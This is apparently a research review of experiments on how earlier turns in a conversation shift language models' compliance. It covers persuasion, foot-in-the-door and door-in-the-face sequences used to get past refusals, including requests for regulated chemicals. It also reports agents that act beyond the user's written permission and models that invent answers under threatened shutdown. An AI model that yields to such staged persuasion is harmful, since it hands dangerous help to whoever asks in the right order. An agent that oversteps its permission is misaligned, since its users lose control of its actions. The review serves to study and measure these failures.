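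Intention-to-treat cannot separate two effects that a gate might have. The gate might raise compliance in the conversations that pass it, and it might also stop others in which the model would have complied. The 6 points are the net result, which is what the company needs to decide whether to use the gated prompt. To learn how the gates affect the model, the experimenter can send the target request in all 1,000 conversations, including those that failed a gate, and count every reply.

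### Repeated chances and judging errors

A gated sequence may also give the model more opportunities to comply, for example if software repeats a question until it gets a "yes", or if an experimenter counts compliance at any point in the conversation. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With a 30% success rate and five tries, this is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, even though the model is no more likely to comply on any single try.

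*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a published study that compared two methods of getting past a model's safeguards. The study judged one method on a single reply per request and the other on the best of 392. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

The formula applies to one request at a time, and using it on an average success rate can exaggerate the result. If half of all requests succeed 60% of the time and the other half never succeed, the average is 30%. But after five tries at each request, only about 49% of the requests will have succeeded at least once, because the other half fail every time.

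Repeated tries within one conversation are not independent, since earlier replies stay in the context. Simhi and colleagues found that refusals carried over more strongly than the other behaviours they measured, so a model that has just refused may well refuse again. The fairest approach is to count only the reply to the target request. If the experimenter allows retries, the cold arm should get the same number of them.

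*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that search budgets and the choice of judge substantially change the reported success rates of multi-turn attempts to get past safeguards.

A judge model can create a difference by making different mistakes in different arms. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula:

observed rate = (share of real successes the judge catches × true rate) + (share of failures it counts as successes × (1 − true rate))

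In their example, two systems each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge scores 80% of each system's replies correctly. Its errors still create a 14-point gap in the average observed rates, which are 60% for one system and 46% for the other. This happens if the judge recognises 90% of the first system's successes but also counts 30% of its failures as successes, while for the second system the figures are 76% and 16%.

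The same could happen between the arms of a gate experiment if, for example, replies at the end of a gated sequence are shorter or refer back to earlier steps. Jordan reduced the risk by using two judge models from developers other than the tested model's own. The judges saw only the final request and reply, without knowing the arm, and a reply counted as compliance only if both agreed. Even blind judges can make more mistakes on one style of reply than another, so it helps to check their accuracy separately in each arm.

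### Direct evidence on explicit gates

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly assigned conversations to explicit if-then gates while holding the content fixed. Claims about gates therefore depend on experiments with related designs.

Armstrong's experiment, which changed only the model's earlier "Yes" or "No", comes closest to separating a change in behaviour from instruction following. Nothing in the conversation asks the model to be consistent, so it can't be obeying an instruction that depends on its earlier answer. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether such an instruction would add to the effect of the answer. The models were open-weight and gave one-word answers, and Qwen3's hidden reasoning was switched off. A commercial model that reasons before it answers may behave differently.

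A direct test would need only four arms. In two, the model answers the gate question itself, and in the other two, the user's message supplies the same answer. Within each pair, one arm continues with "If the answer is yes, go on to the next step" and the other with a neutral phrase of equal length. All four end with the target request.

If the models are only obeying the gate, the "if" should have the same effect whether the model or the user gave the answer. If giving an answer is enough to raise compliance, compliance should be higher when the model gave the answer itself, with or without the "if". If gates strengthen commitment, the "if" should raise compliance more when the model gave the answer. This extra rise is the effect of the "if" when the model gave the answer minus its effect when the user did.

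With compliance near 35%, an experiment would need about 2,900 conversations per arm to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra rise of 5 percentage points. That is modest compared with the more than 200,000 conversations that Laban and colleagues simulated for an estimated $5,000.

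## Experiments that put a small request before a larger one

Meincke and colleagues tested the foot-in-the-door technique on three commercial models as part of a study of persuasion published in *PNAS* in May 2026. When an easier, related request came first, compliance with the target request rose from 47% to 83%. This increase is larger than most experiments on people have found, but it is unclear how much of it comes from the model having agreed to the easier request.

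### The 2026 experiment

The three models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and all of them reasoned before answering. Every target request asked for help making a regulated chemical. The researchers used six chemicals, each from a different category on official US lists. After testing every candidate, they chose from those that the models neither always refused nor always helped with.

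This choice left room for compliance to rise or fall, but it also makes the compliance rates weak evidence of how often these models help with dangerous requests in general.

The researchers tested seven principles of persuasion from the work of Robert Cialdini, a co-author of the paper. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control version without the persuasion. They ran 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations of three models, six chemicals, seven principles and two prompt versions, or 126,000 conversations in all.

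A judge model scored each reply as no compliance, partial compliance or full compliance, with partial answers leaving out key details. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, describes the overall rates as covering compliance "in some capacity", so those rates appear to include partial answers.

| Principle | What the persuasive version added | Control | Persuasive version | Difference in points |
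|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | An easier related request, which the model granted first | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | A family tie | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | A claim that others commonly do the same | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | A famous expert as the person asking | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | Time pressure | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | A favour that had taken more effort | 24% | 31% | 7 |
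| All seven | | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. The commitment principle accounts for about a third of the overall gain. The average rise is 16 points across all the principles and about 12 points when commitment is excluded.

The researchers warn against reading the table as a ranking, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each appeal and varied a lot between individual cases. In one example from Knowledge at Wharton, Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance for one chemical rose from 6% to 66% when a relative asked instead of a stranger, but the average gain for that principle was only 22 points.

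Two of the researchers told Dolan that they had to make some appeals subtler because compliance fell sharply when newer models detected a tactic. A small request before a larger one may be harder to detect, since each request can look ordinary on its own.

To check the judge model, two human raters scored a sample of 70 conversations. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at about .73, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking. If the sample was spread evenly, it contained only five conversations for each version of each principle, which is too few to show whether the judge was equally accurate in both versions. A judge that consistently scores too high can also correlate well with human raters.

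Still, judging errors would have to be very lopsided to produce a 36-point gap. Chance is an even less likely explanation, because each version of the commitment prompt had 9,000 conversations, so the margin of error is only about 1 point. But those conversations covered just six target requests, and the effect may not hold for others.

### What the commitment control leaves open

Meincke and colleagues describe their control prompts as similar to the persuasive ones in length, tone and context, but the commitment control made its request without any earlier exchange. The persuasive version therefore added a related answer and an extra turn, and may also have made the user seem more like someone with an ordinary interest in chemistry.

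The other controls show how much the choice of baseline matters. All seven used the same six target requests and the same three models, and none contained the persuasion under test, but their compliance rates ranged from 19% to 57%, a 38-point spread that is slightly larger than the commitment effect.

The reciprocity prompts give limited evidence about the effect of the related answer. In the published example, both versions include notes on the easier chemical from the commitment example, but the user supplies them. The versions differ only in how much effort the user put into copying the notes. Compliance was 24% in one version and 31% in the other, well below the 47% for the cold request.

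If a related answer in the context were enough to raise compliance, these rates should have been higher than the cold rate. This is some evidence against the useful-information explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the reciprocity prompts also mentioned a favour and put everything in one message. A model might reasonably be more likely to refuse a user who provides notes and then asks for something similar.

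The commitment test also had no harmless warm-up turn like the one Jordan used. But the 1966 telephone study did check whether contact with the caller alone was enough to make people agree to the larger request.

A rise from 47% to 83% between two groups of equal size corresponds to a correlation of about .38, compared with a pooled correlation of .17 in the research on people. But the experiments on people usually gave participants no worked answer to a nearly identical request, so the larger correlation doesn't show that models are more inclined than people to stay consistent.

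The result also has limited relevance to conditional gates, because the commitment prompt doesn't state that answering the first question obliges the model to answer the second. The design most resembles a staged prompt whose early steps are smaller versions of the last one, such as sorting an easy clause before a hard one in the contract example. The experiment didn't test accepting a definition, which is a different kind of step.

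### The 2025 study of GPT-4o mini

An earlier study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found a larger effect using the same seven principles. Across 28,000 conversations, it asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to help make a restricted drug. A judge model scored each reply yes or no for compliance. Overall compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0%.

When an easier request came first, the model complied with both target requests 100% of the time. Without the easier request, it complied with the insult request 18.8% of the time and the drug request 0.7% of the time.

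The insult result is useful for comparing explanations because the easier request was for a milder insult. Writing a mild insult teaches the model nothing it needs to know to write a harsher one, so the first reply probably didn't help as a worked example. Pattern continuation fits better, since the model could repeat its first reply with one word changed. The model could also have reasonably inferred from the two requests that the user wanted insults.

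The drug result shows that an effect measured against a single baseline can be very misleading. Compliance was 0.7% when no smaller request came first, but 99.9% in the control for the liking principle, which put different wording around the same question and did not praise the model. Against that control, the small request would have added 0.1 percentage points instead of 99.3.

The researchers also ran a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, in which persuasion raised average compliance from 23% to 33%. These averages exclude 22 of the 49 combinations of request and principle. In 12 of those, the model always complied with the control version, so persuasion could not raise compliance. In the other 10, it never complied with either version. Persuasion failed in those 10, and counting them as zero gains would reduce the average gain from 10.4 percentage points to about 7.6.

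Meincke and colleagues now describe the 2025 work as preliminary. The 2026 study tested three newer models from different developers instead of one older model, and six more systematically chosen requests instead of two hand-picked ones. It also scored partial answers and reported how well the judge's scores matched those of human raters. The average gain fell from about 39 points to 16, and the commitment gain from about 90 points to 36.

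The researchers suggest that the gain was smaller because GPT-4o mini was a smaller model that did not reason before answering, and because the insult was an easier request. The second reason doesn't fit their 2025 results very well. Persuasion raised compliance by 39 points for the insult and 38 for the drug, so dropping the insult should have made almost no difference. Newer models may well be harder to persuade, but the prompts, targets and scoring also changed.

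### A longer series of small steps

Some experiments increase the request in small steps rather than all at once. In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) gave 11 open-weight models the role of a teacher who punishes a learner with simulated electric shocks. The shocks grew stronger across 12 numbered buttons. If a model refused, a scripted experimenter urged it to continue, up to five times. The researchers ran 30 trials per model in each of eight conditions, 2,640 in all.

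Most models reached the last button or came close to it in at least some trials. This resembles a foot-in-the-door effect with many small steps, but no trial began with the last button, so a model that pressed it after the earlier ones might also have pressed it if it had come first.

The software also gave some models extra chances to comply. Each reply had to start with a fixed word for pressing or refusing. When a model refused in its own words, the software discarded the reply and prompted the model again, and the model sometimes complied on a later try. Repeated attempts could therefore explain part of the apparent growth in obedience.

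One comparison bears on pattern continuation. In half the conditions, the software removed the models' comments from the transcript and kept only the words for pressing or refusing. In those conditions, the models were more willing to continue. Pihlakas and Dagohoy suspect that a row of identical action words is an easy pattern to extend. But the software also deleted any objections the models had written, which removed a reason to stop.

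### A null result under pressure to invent answers

The foot-in-the-door technique, making a small request before a larger one, doesn't always work on models. The clearest null result comes from a follow-up to Kumar (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*. The paper tested whether 11 models could recognise unanswerable questions, ask for clarification and find errors. An instruction such as "Do not refuse" significantly lowered accuracy in eight of them, even without a threat. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 100% to 15.7% when the instruction came with a threat. Removing the instruction while keeping the threat restored its performance.

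The follow-up, from May 2026, tested eight models with questions about things that do not exist, such as the capital of an invented country. It measured resistance, the share of replies in which the model declined to make something up. The system prompt applied five levels of pressure. Resistance was 87.6% with no pressure and 90.7% when the prompt encouraged the model to try. It fell to 64.7% when the prompt forbade the model to say that it didn't know, 53.7% when the prompt demanded an answer without exception, and 51.5% when the prompt threatened shutdown.

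To test for commitment, the experimenter kept the fourth level of pressure and had each model answer three true factual questions first. Resistance rose by 0.6 points, from 53.7% to 54.3%, whereas a foot-in-the-door effect should have lowered it. Forbidding the model to admit ignorance had lowered resistance by 26 points, so in this experiment a direct instruction had a far larger effect than answering a few earlier questions.

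If the 637 replies in each condition are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4.9 points to a rise of about 6.1. This rules out a large foot-in-the-door effect of this kind, but not one of nearly 5 points.

The write-up overstates the test's sensitivity. It puts the chance of detecting a true 5-point effect at roughly 80%, even after correcting for multiple comparisons. The chance was about 43% at the usual significance threshold, and about 9% with the correction for 28 comparisons used for the study's main result. Reaching 80% at the usual threshold would take about 1,600 replies per condition.

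The experimenter also concluded that the probability of a foot-in-the-door effect on invented answers had dropped from 65–75% to 15–25%. That is roughly right if the only alternative to no effect is a 5-point fall in resistance, because the observed result is about seven times as likely with no effect as with a 5-point fall. But the result is only about 1.5 times as likely with no effect as with a 2-point fall, so it is weak evidence against a small effect.

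Answering questions that have true answers is also a weak form of commitment. A model that correctly names the capital of Portugal hasn't agreed to invent a capital for somewhere else. Having answered correctly should make it less likely to invent one if it keeps telling the truth, but more likely if it merely keeps answering every question. These two tendencies could cancel out. A stronger test would first get the model to invent something minor, or to agree to answer whatever comes next.

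The experimenter suggests instead that the instruction had already pushed the models as far as they would go. That explanation seems unlikely, because the models still resisted in more than half of the conversations, and most of them had room to give way further. Resistance at this level of pressure ranged from 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 14.3% for Qwen 2.5-72B, although the Qwen figure comes from far fewer replies.

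An average over eight models could also hide opposite effects in different models. *Automating Deception* (2025) found that conversation history raised harmful compliance by up to 32 percentage points in one model family and hardly at all in another.

### When the earlier questions share a topic

In the follow-up, earlier answers did matter when they came from the same field as the target request. All the rates below are from the fourth level of pressure.

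| Field of the target request | Earlier questions | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | None | 53.7% |
| Geography | Three true factual questions | 54.3% |
| Geography | Three true geography questions | 72.2% |
| Medicine, law and technology | None | 70.5% |
| Medicine | Three true medical questions | 42.2% |

In geography, resistance rose by 18.5 points, far more than chance would explain. The experimenter suggests that answering real questions gave the models a reference for what a known answer looks like, which made the invented place stand out. If so, the effect came from useful information rather than commitment. The result also fits Jordan's finding that a harmless warm-up turn made models less likely to comply.

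In medicine, the same kind of warm-up appeared to lower resistance by 28.3 points. The experimenter attributes this to the three correct answers putting the model in the role of a medical expert, who is then expected to know the next answer too. That could be a kind of progressive commitment, since the earlier answers would establish a role that the model keeps playing. But this explanation is a guess, and the result itself is uncertain.

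The second experiment had only 360 replies. If they were evenly divided, each condition had about 45, and the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 9 to 48 points. The 70.5% is also an average over medicine, law and technology, so if the 42.2% covers only medicine, some of the gap could be a difference between fields.

Scoring is a bigger problem. The experimenter scored replies in two ways, with a program that looked for set patterns of words and with a judge model. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.402 in geography and 0.078 in the other fields. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement that chance would produce:

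kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each scorer counts 70% of replies as resisting. They would then agree on 58% of replies by chance. A kappa of 0.402 would mean that they agreed on about 75%, and a kappa of 0.078 that they agreed on about 61%.

Kappa can be low even when scorers mostly agree. In *The Compliance Trap*, Kumar used two methods to look for signs of scheming, which were very rare. The methods agreed on more than 91% of replies for every model, yet kappa was close to zero for nearly all of them, because two methods that almost never find scheming would agree most of the time by chance. This explanation is less convincing for the low kappa in the follow-up, where resisting and inventing were both common.

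The experimenter blames the word-matching program, which was designed for geography and missed some invented medical answers, and therefore used the judge model's scores for the other fields. This may well have been the better choice, but the medical result now depends on the judge model's scores alone, which the word-matching scores could not confirm. The study was also run by an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the eight models under test. However, the experimenter had fixed the questions and scoring rules beforehand, and the geography result would still be null without Claude's results. The medical reversal needs a new test with more replies and human scorers before anyone relies on it.

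## Experiments that begin with a refused request

People are somewhat more likely to grant a request after refusing a larger one. This sequence, called the door-in-the-face technique, has raised compliance in some language models and lowered it in others.

The closest equivalent in a staged prompt occurs when the model answers "no" at a gate and the user then asks for something easier. The company with the supplier contracts might ask the model to certify a whole contract as safe, get a refusal, and then ask for its opinion on the riskiest clause. None of the experiments on models described below used an explicit if-then condition, so they cannot show what effect adding a gate would have.

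### Door-in-the-face in people

Robert Cialdini and colleagues introduced the technique of following a refused request with a smaller one in 1975. In one experiment, they asked students at Arizona State University to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Of the students who heard only this request, 16.7% agreed, compared with 50.0% of those who had first refused to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre for two years. Cialdini attributed the difference to reciprocity, meaning that people feel obliged to make a concession when the requester has made one.

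Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?* and found similar compliance rates. In an account for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Genschow reports that they approached 410 people on the Cologne campus. Some heard another small request before the zoo request, much like a warm-up turn. People who had refused the large request complied more often than either this group or those who heard only the zoo request, so the conclusion was the same with both baselines.

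The average effect is much smaller than the 1975 result of 50.0% against 16.7%, which is a correlation of about .35 for groups of equal size. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) pooled 78 comparisons and found a correlation of .126 for agreeing to the smaller request. For doing what was asked, the correlation was .052, which could be chance. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) found .14 for agreeing and .08 for doing. Evidently some people who agree never follow through. This gap doesn't arise when a chat model is asked for an opinion, because the model complies by giving one.

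A fall in compliance after a refusal is not unique to language models. UT Austin News' *Popular ‘Door-in-the-Face’ Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) reports that the technique could also backfire on people who think less concretely.

### The nine-model study

Jordan's September 2026 study tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each of its 60 target requests was for a single negative opinion about real institutions, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about problems it has known about for years. The larger version of that request was to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct and call anyone who disagreed a fool or brainwashed.

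Each model received every target request in four conditions: with no earlier turn, after a larger version of the same request, after a harmless factual question on the same topic, and after a larger request on an unrelated topic. The model wrote its own reply to the earlier turn. With ten repetitions, each condition had 600 conversations per model.

Jordan counted a reply as compliance only if two judge models agreed that it was, so partial answers and replies on which the judges disagreed counted as non-compliance. A human reader checked 100 replies from the screening stage. The judges agreed with each other on 89 of these, and the human agreed with them on 81 of the 89. In seven of the other eight, the human saw compliance that the judges had missed, so the compliance rates may be slightly low.

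| Model | Cold | After warm-up | After larger request | Change from cold, in points | Change from warm-up, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 | +55.0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 | +17.3 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 | +32.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 | +32.3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 | +13.5 |
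| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 | +39.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 | +1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 | +8.3 |

Compared with making the request cold, making a larger request first raised compliance in four Anthropic models and lowered it in Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The changes in GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with cold requests at similar rates, but on 29 of the 60 requests, compliance rose in Opus 5 and fell in Gemini 3.1 Pro. No request showed the reverse.

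### Incomplete refusals

The Opus 5 result, the largest in the study, only partly reflects refusals, because Opus 5 cleanly refused the larger request in only 57.5% of conversations. In others it gave a partial answer or the full ranking. It complied with the target request 42.3% of the time after a clean refusal and at least 97% of the time otherwise.

More than 60% of the compliant replies therefore came from conversations in which Opus 5 had not fully refused. Those conversations look more like foot-in-the-door, since the model had already given the user some of what they wanted.

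The refusals still seem to matter. When Jordan kept only the clean refusals and compared each request with its own cold rate, the gain was 33.7 points, or 27.0 when requests with more clean refusals were given more weight. Subtracting the overall cold rate from 42.3% gives a gain of only 13 points, but that compares different mixes of requests. The 33.7 and 27.0 figures select conversations by how the model responded to the first turn, whereas the intention-to-treat figure of 36.5 measures the effect of making the larger request, whether or not the model refuses it.

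### Why the warm-up changes the answer

Asking the harmless factual question first lowered compliance in all nine models, by 17.8 points on average. For the advertising item, the question was what services advertising agencies commonly offer. Haiku 4.5 gave the opinion about 30% of the time without an earlier question, but almost never after answering one like this. The drop was statistically significant in seven models. The other two, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5, complied so rarely without the earlier question that their rates could hardly fall further.

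Using only the warm-up as a baseline would have made the larger request appear to raise compliance in every model. GPT-5.6 sol's 15.5-point loss would have looked like a 2.3-point gain, and GPT-5 mini's change, which could be chance, would have looked like a gain of almost 40 points.

Jordan argues for the cold baseline, which is the right one for a user deciding whether to make a larger request first or ask directly.

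It is not clear why the warm-up had this effect. A neutral, factual answer may set a pattern that a blunt opinion about the worst company in the field would break. Conversation in general does not seem to be the cause, because Jordan found no such drop when the target requests came from public benchmarks.

### What the unrelated refusal adds

A model that has just refused one request may respond differently to the next, whatever it is. The unrelated-refusal arm tests this by making the larger, refused request about a different topic. For example, if the model refuses to rank every airline and the user then asks about advertising agencies, the user hasn't scaled back the original request.

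Jordan remeasured the cold and larger-request arms alongside this one, and the new rates were within about two percentage points of the old ones. The unrelated larger request raised compliance from 27.2% to 44.0% in Opus 5 and from 5.7% to 16.3% in Opus 4.5. It made no clear difference in Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8 and lowered compliance in the other five models.

All nine models complied more after refusing a related larger request than after refusing an unrelated one, and the difference was significant in seven. Jordan calls this difference a "concession premium". In Haiku 4.5, compliance fell by 30.5 points after an unrelated refusal and by 18.2 after a related one, so the premium of about 12 points offset only part of the drop. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, the premium was only 0.7 points.

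The premium may not be a concession effect, because the related arm also keeps the conversation on one topic and leaves the model's own remarks about the relevant companies in the transcript, sometimes including part of a ranking. The premium barely changed when Jordan kept only conversations in which the model had declined the first request, but the main analysis counted partial answers as declining. When Jordan required a clean refusal, the premium on the benchmark requests shrank and was no longer significant for any model.

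### Requests for a judgement and requests for something usable

Jordan screened six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks to test whether the technique works on models' ordinary refusals. The experiment required requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, but only 1.9% to 15.0% of the retested refusals qualified, depending on the model.

No model gained significantly from the larger request on this set. The largest gain was 4.0 points, in GPT-5 mini. Opus 5 fell by 13.3 points, but it had only 30 suitable requests with one conversation per arm. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 33.3 points to a rise of 6.7, so the fall could be chance, but a gain close to 36.5 points is very unlikely.

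Jordan attributes the difference to the kind of output requested. Most refused benchmark requests were for something usable, such as instructions, code or a message to send, whereas the 60 opinion requests were only for a judgement. When Jordan rewrote 265 of the benchmark requests to ask for an explanation of the same topic, the models consistently answered 263 of them. If rewriting had made no difference, they would have consistently answered about 29.

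This is strong evidence that the kind of output affects whether a model refuses, though Jordan didn't run a control that reworded the requests without changing what they asked for. It is much weaker evidence about how a model responds when the user backs down, because the rewritten requests didn't follow a refusal.

Without looking at the outcomes, Jordan labelled the benchmark requests by whether they asked for a judgement or explanation, or for something usable. Starting with the larger request raised compliance by 20.5 points for the first kind and lowered it by 11.7 points for the second, but these figures pool six models with one conversation per arm. In a broader pool of 39 requests for a judgement or explanation, the gain was 6.4 points, with an interval from −4.6 to 17.7. Asking for a judgement may be necessary for the technique to work, but nobody has shown that it is enough.

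### How far the nine-model result reaches

All 60 opinion requests are in English and follow one template, and AI models wrote most of them. The results are therefore weak evidence about other kinds of request, as the benchmark test shows. Developers can update eight of the nine models without changing their names, so the figures for those eight describe the models as they were in August 2026.

Jordan kept a request only if Opus 5 had refused it at least once in four cold tries. Choosing requests this way can make compliance appear to rise, because a model that refused by chance will tend to comply more often on a later try. Jordan avoided this by measuring the cold compliance rate again in the main experiment.

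The choice still limited how far other models' answer rates could move in one direction. GPT-5.6 sol always answered 26 of the requests without any earlier prompts, so its rate on those could only fall. On the other 34, its rate fell by 13.5 points. In a stricter check the drop was 12.1 points, which could be due to chance. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.5 had little room to fall. These limits don't explain the difference between Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which started with nearly the same answer rate.

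### Repeating a refused request

In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user repeats a refused request without scaling it back. They used 50 cybersecurity requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Before each request, they added two invented exchanges to the transcript in which the model appeared to refuse, or to grant, the same request. Across eight models, compliance was 75.3% with no earlier exchanges, 57.8% after the invented refusals and 81.0% after the invented acceptances.

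The invented refusals lowered compliance in every model. This fits Jordan's idea that a model keeps to the policy it stated in its last turn, since a refusal also applies when the same request is repeated. Pattern continuation would lead to the same result. After an invented refusal of a clearly harmless request, however, the models still complied in 397 of 400 conversations.

New information seems to be what helps after a real refusal. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, gave 14 models requests that sounded harmful but had a harmless purpose, then continued the conversation. They scored how much of the harmless information the user needed the models had provided by the end. The score rose by 24 to 51 points from the first reply when the user explained the purpose along the way, and by 5 to 20 points when the user only objected, reworded the request or made small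 talk.

Some of the rise in both groups is automatic, because the score counts anything the model provides at any turn, so the difference between the groups is more informative. Turns in which the user objected or reworded the request got 7.1 points less than a model's average turn, while turns in which the user explained the purpose got 16.4 points more. But with explanations, the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply also rose, by 4.3 points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 55.6 in Qwen3-Next-80B, although longer conversations also give a model more chances to produce one.

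### The apparent conflict with foot-in-the-door

Answering an easy question on the same topic lowered compliance in Jordan's study but raised it by 36 points in the commitment test by Meincke and colleagues. The choice of models can't explain the conflict, because Jordan's nine models included all three that Meincke and colleagues tested. Jordan reports the results for each model separately.

| Model | Before and after a smaller request that the model granted (Meincke and colleagues) | Before and after a harmless factual question (Jordan) |
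|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 32.7% to 65.8% | 46.0% to 11.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.2% to 86.1% | 14.2% to 3.7% |
| Haiku 4.5 | up 15.9 points | 29.8% to 0.3% |

Haiku 4.5 may have shown a smaller gain only because its compliance rate was already high. For the three models to average 47% without the smaller request, Haiku 4.5 must have complied about 82% of the time, which left room for a rise of at most 18 points. Jordan instead takes the smaller gain as a sign that the ranking of techniques differs between models.

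The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the earlier turns drew out different kinds of reply. Meincke and colleagues had the model grant a smaller version of the target request, so its first reply was an example of the behaviour they then measured. Jordan's warm-up drew out neutral facts, while the target request was for an unflattering opinion. A model that continues a pattern, or keeps to the policy in its last reply, would be more likely to comply in the first experiment and less likely to in the second.

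The target requests also differ. Meincke and colleagues asked for something usable, and most of the benchmark requests on which Jordan's warm-up had little or no effect were also for something usable. A harmless question may lower compliance only when the next request is for an opinion, in which case the two studies do not conflict.

But models do not always comply more often after granting a related request. Yang and colleagues also wrote dialogues that built up to a cybersecurity task through an explanation, a discussion of feasibility and a limited demonstration, and then asked for another version. Compliance was 57.2%, compared with 74.2% when the original request was made without earlier turns. It fell in six of the eight models. The final request was worded differently from the original, so the earlier steps may not explain the drop, but a simple foot-in-the-door account predicts a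 rise.

One reason may be that the steps revealed the user's goal. Among replies that changed from compliance to refusal, 54.3% referred to the earlier conversation, compared with 4.7% of those that stayed compliant. This can't be the only reason, because compliance with clearly harmless requests also fell, from 99.5% to 90.0%.

The two models that rose were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, but much of their gain may have come from OpenAI's filters rather than the models themselves. The filters blocked 29 of the cold requests to these models and none of the stepwise ones. Jordan excluded such blocks from the analysis, reasoning that earlier turns can't affect them, but here they disappeared when the same task was presented as a dialogue.

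To settle this, an experimenter would have to put both kinds of earlier turn before the same target requests. One group of conversations could start with the factual question about advertising agencies and another with a milder opinion question, such as which agency has the best reputation, before each moves on to Jordan's opinion requests. If the model is following the example of its last reply, the milder opinion question should raise compliance and the factual question should lower it. If both lower it, any earlier exchange on the topic makes the model more cautious for requests like these.

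## Experiments with agents that have agreed to a limited task

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending an email, deleting a file or publishing a document. If an agent agrees to draft a report and then tries to publish it, an experimenter can compare the attempt with what the user permitted, without having to judge whether the agent's reply sounded eager or reluctant.

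In one October 2026 experiment, reminding agents of their earlier agreement more than doubled how often they asked to publish without approval. But agents that had never agreed to anything asked even more often.

### Scoring actions against a written permission

Scoring actions this way requires a written record of the permission, separate from the conversation. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a contract for each of 286 tasks, containing the user's instruction, the criteria for finishing the task and the actions the user did not authorise. In one task, the user lets an agent consult a programming forum but not post there. An agent that posts some of the user's code there and then reports the correct fix has finished the task but exceeded its permission.

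Four models exceeded their permission in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 19.1% among runs in which they finished the task, so checking only the finished work would have missed most of the violations.

A written permission can still be ambiguous. A human and the judge model disagreed on 3 of 100 runs. In one of these, the user asked an agent to send a booking agent some performance dates, and the first agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The human thought this exceeded the permission, but the judge model did not flag it.

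A program can do the scoring instead. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared every tool call with a list of forbidden calls. This makes the scoring consistent, but it misses any violation that isn't on the list.

The results also show that a low violation rate can be misleading, because an agent that does little has few chances to overstep its limits. Llama 4 Maverick broke the limits in 2.9% of runs, the lowest rate among 13 models, but it finished only 26.9% of its tasks.

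An agent that exceeds its permission may not know that the permission has changed, so exceeding it isn't always evidence of commitment. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), five models mostly completed service tasks through unauthorised effects after "silent owner changes", but notices helped them follow the rule.

### An agreement to prepare a brief

In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) tested whether an outside agent could use a limited agreement to get more than the user had allowed. A coordinator agent had to prepare a short brief about an event or a resource such as equipment. It could ask other agents to research the facts, check them and publish the result.

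In the main comparison, the coordinator first agreed to prepare a cited brief and get a separate review of the evidence. An adversarial agent then proposed releasing the brief externally. The user's permission record, which the coordinator could see, did not include approval for the release. In one version of the proposal, the adversarial agent also cited the coordinator's earlier agreement as a reason for the release.

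Boots counted a request for release as a violation even though the software blocked it. This measures what the agent tried to do, which is the relevant outcome for commitment.

Each of the four arms had 60 conversations. In the acknowledgment arm, the coordinator acknowledged a message but did not agree to do the work.

| Arm | Unauthorised requests | Finished the required work | Apparent effect of agreement plus appeal, against this arm |
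|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 | −3.3 points |
| Acknowledgment | 4 of 60 | 0 of 60 | +90.0 points |
| Agreement | 26 of 60 | 60 of 60 | +53.3 points |
| Agreement plus appeal | 58 of 60 | 60 of 60 | |

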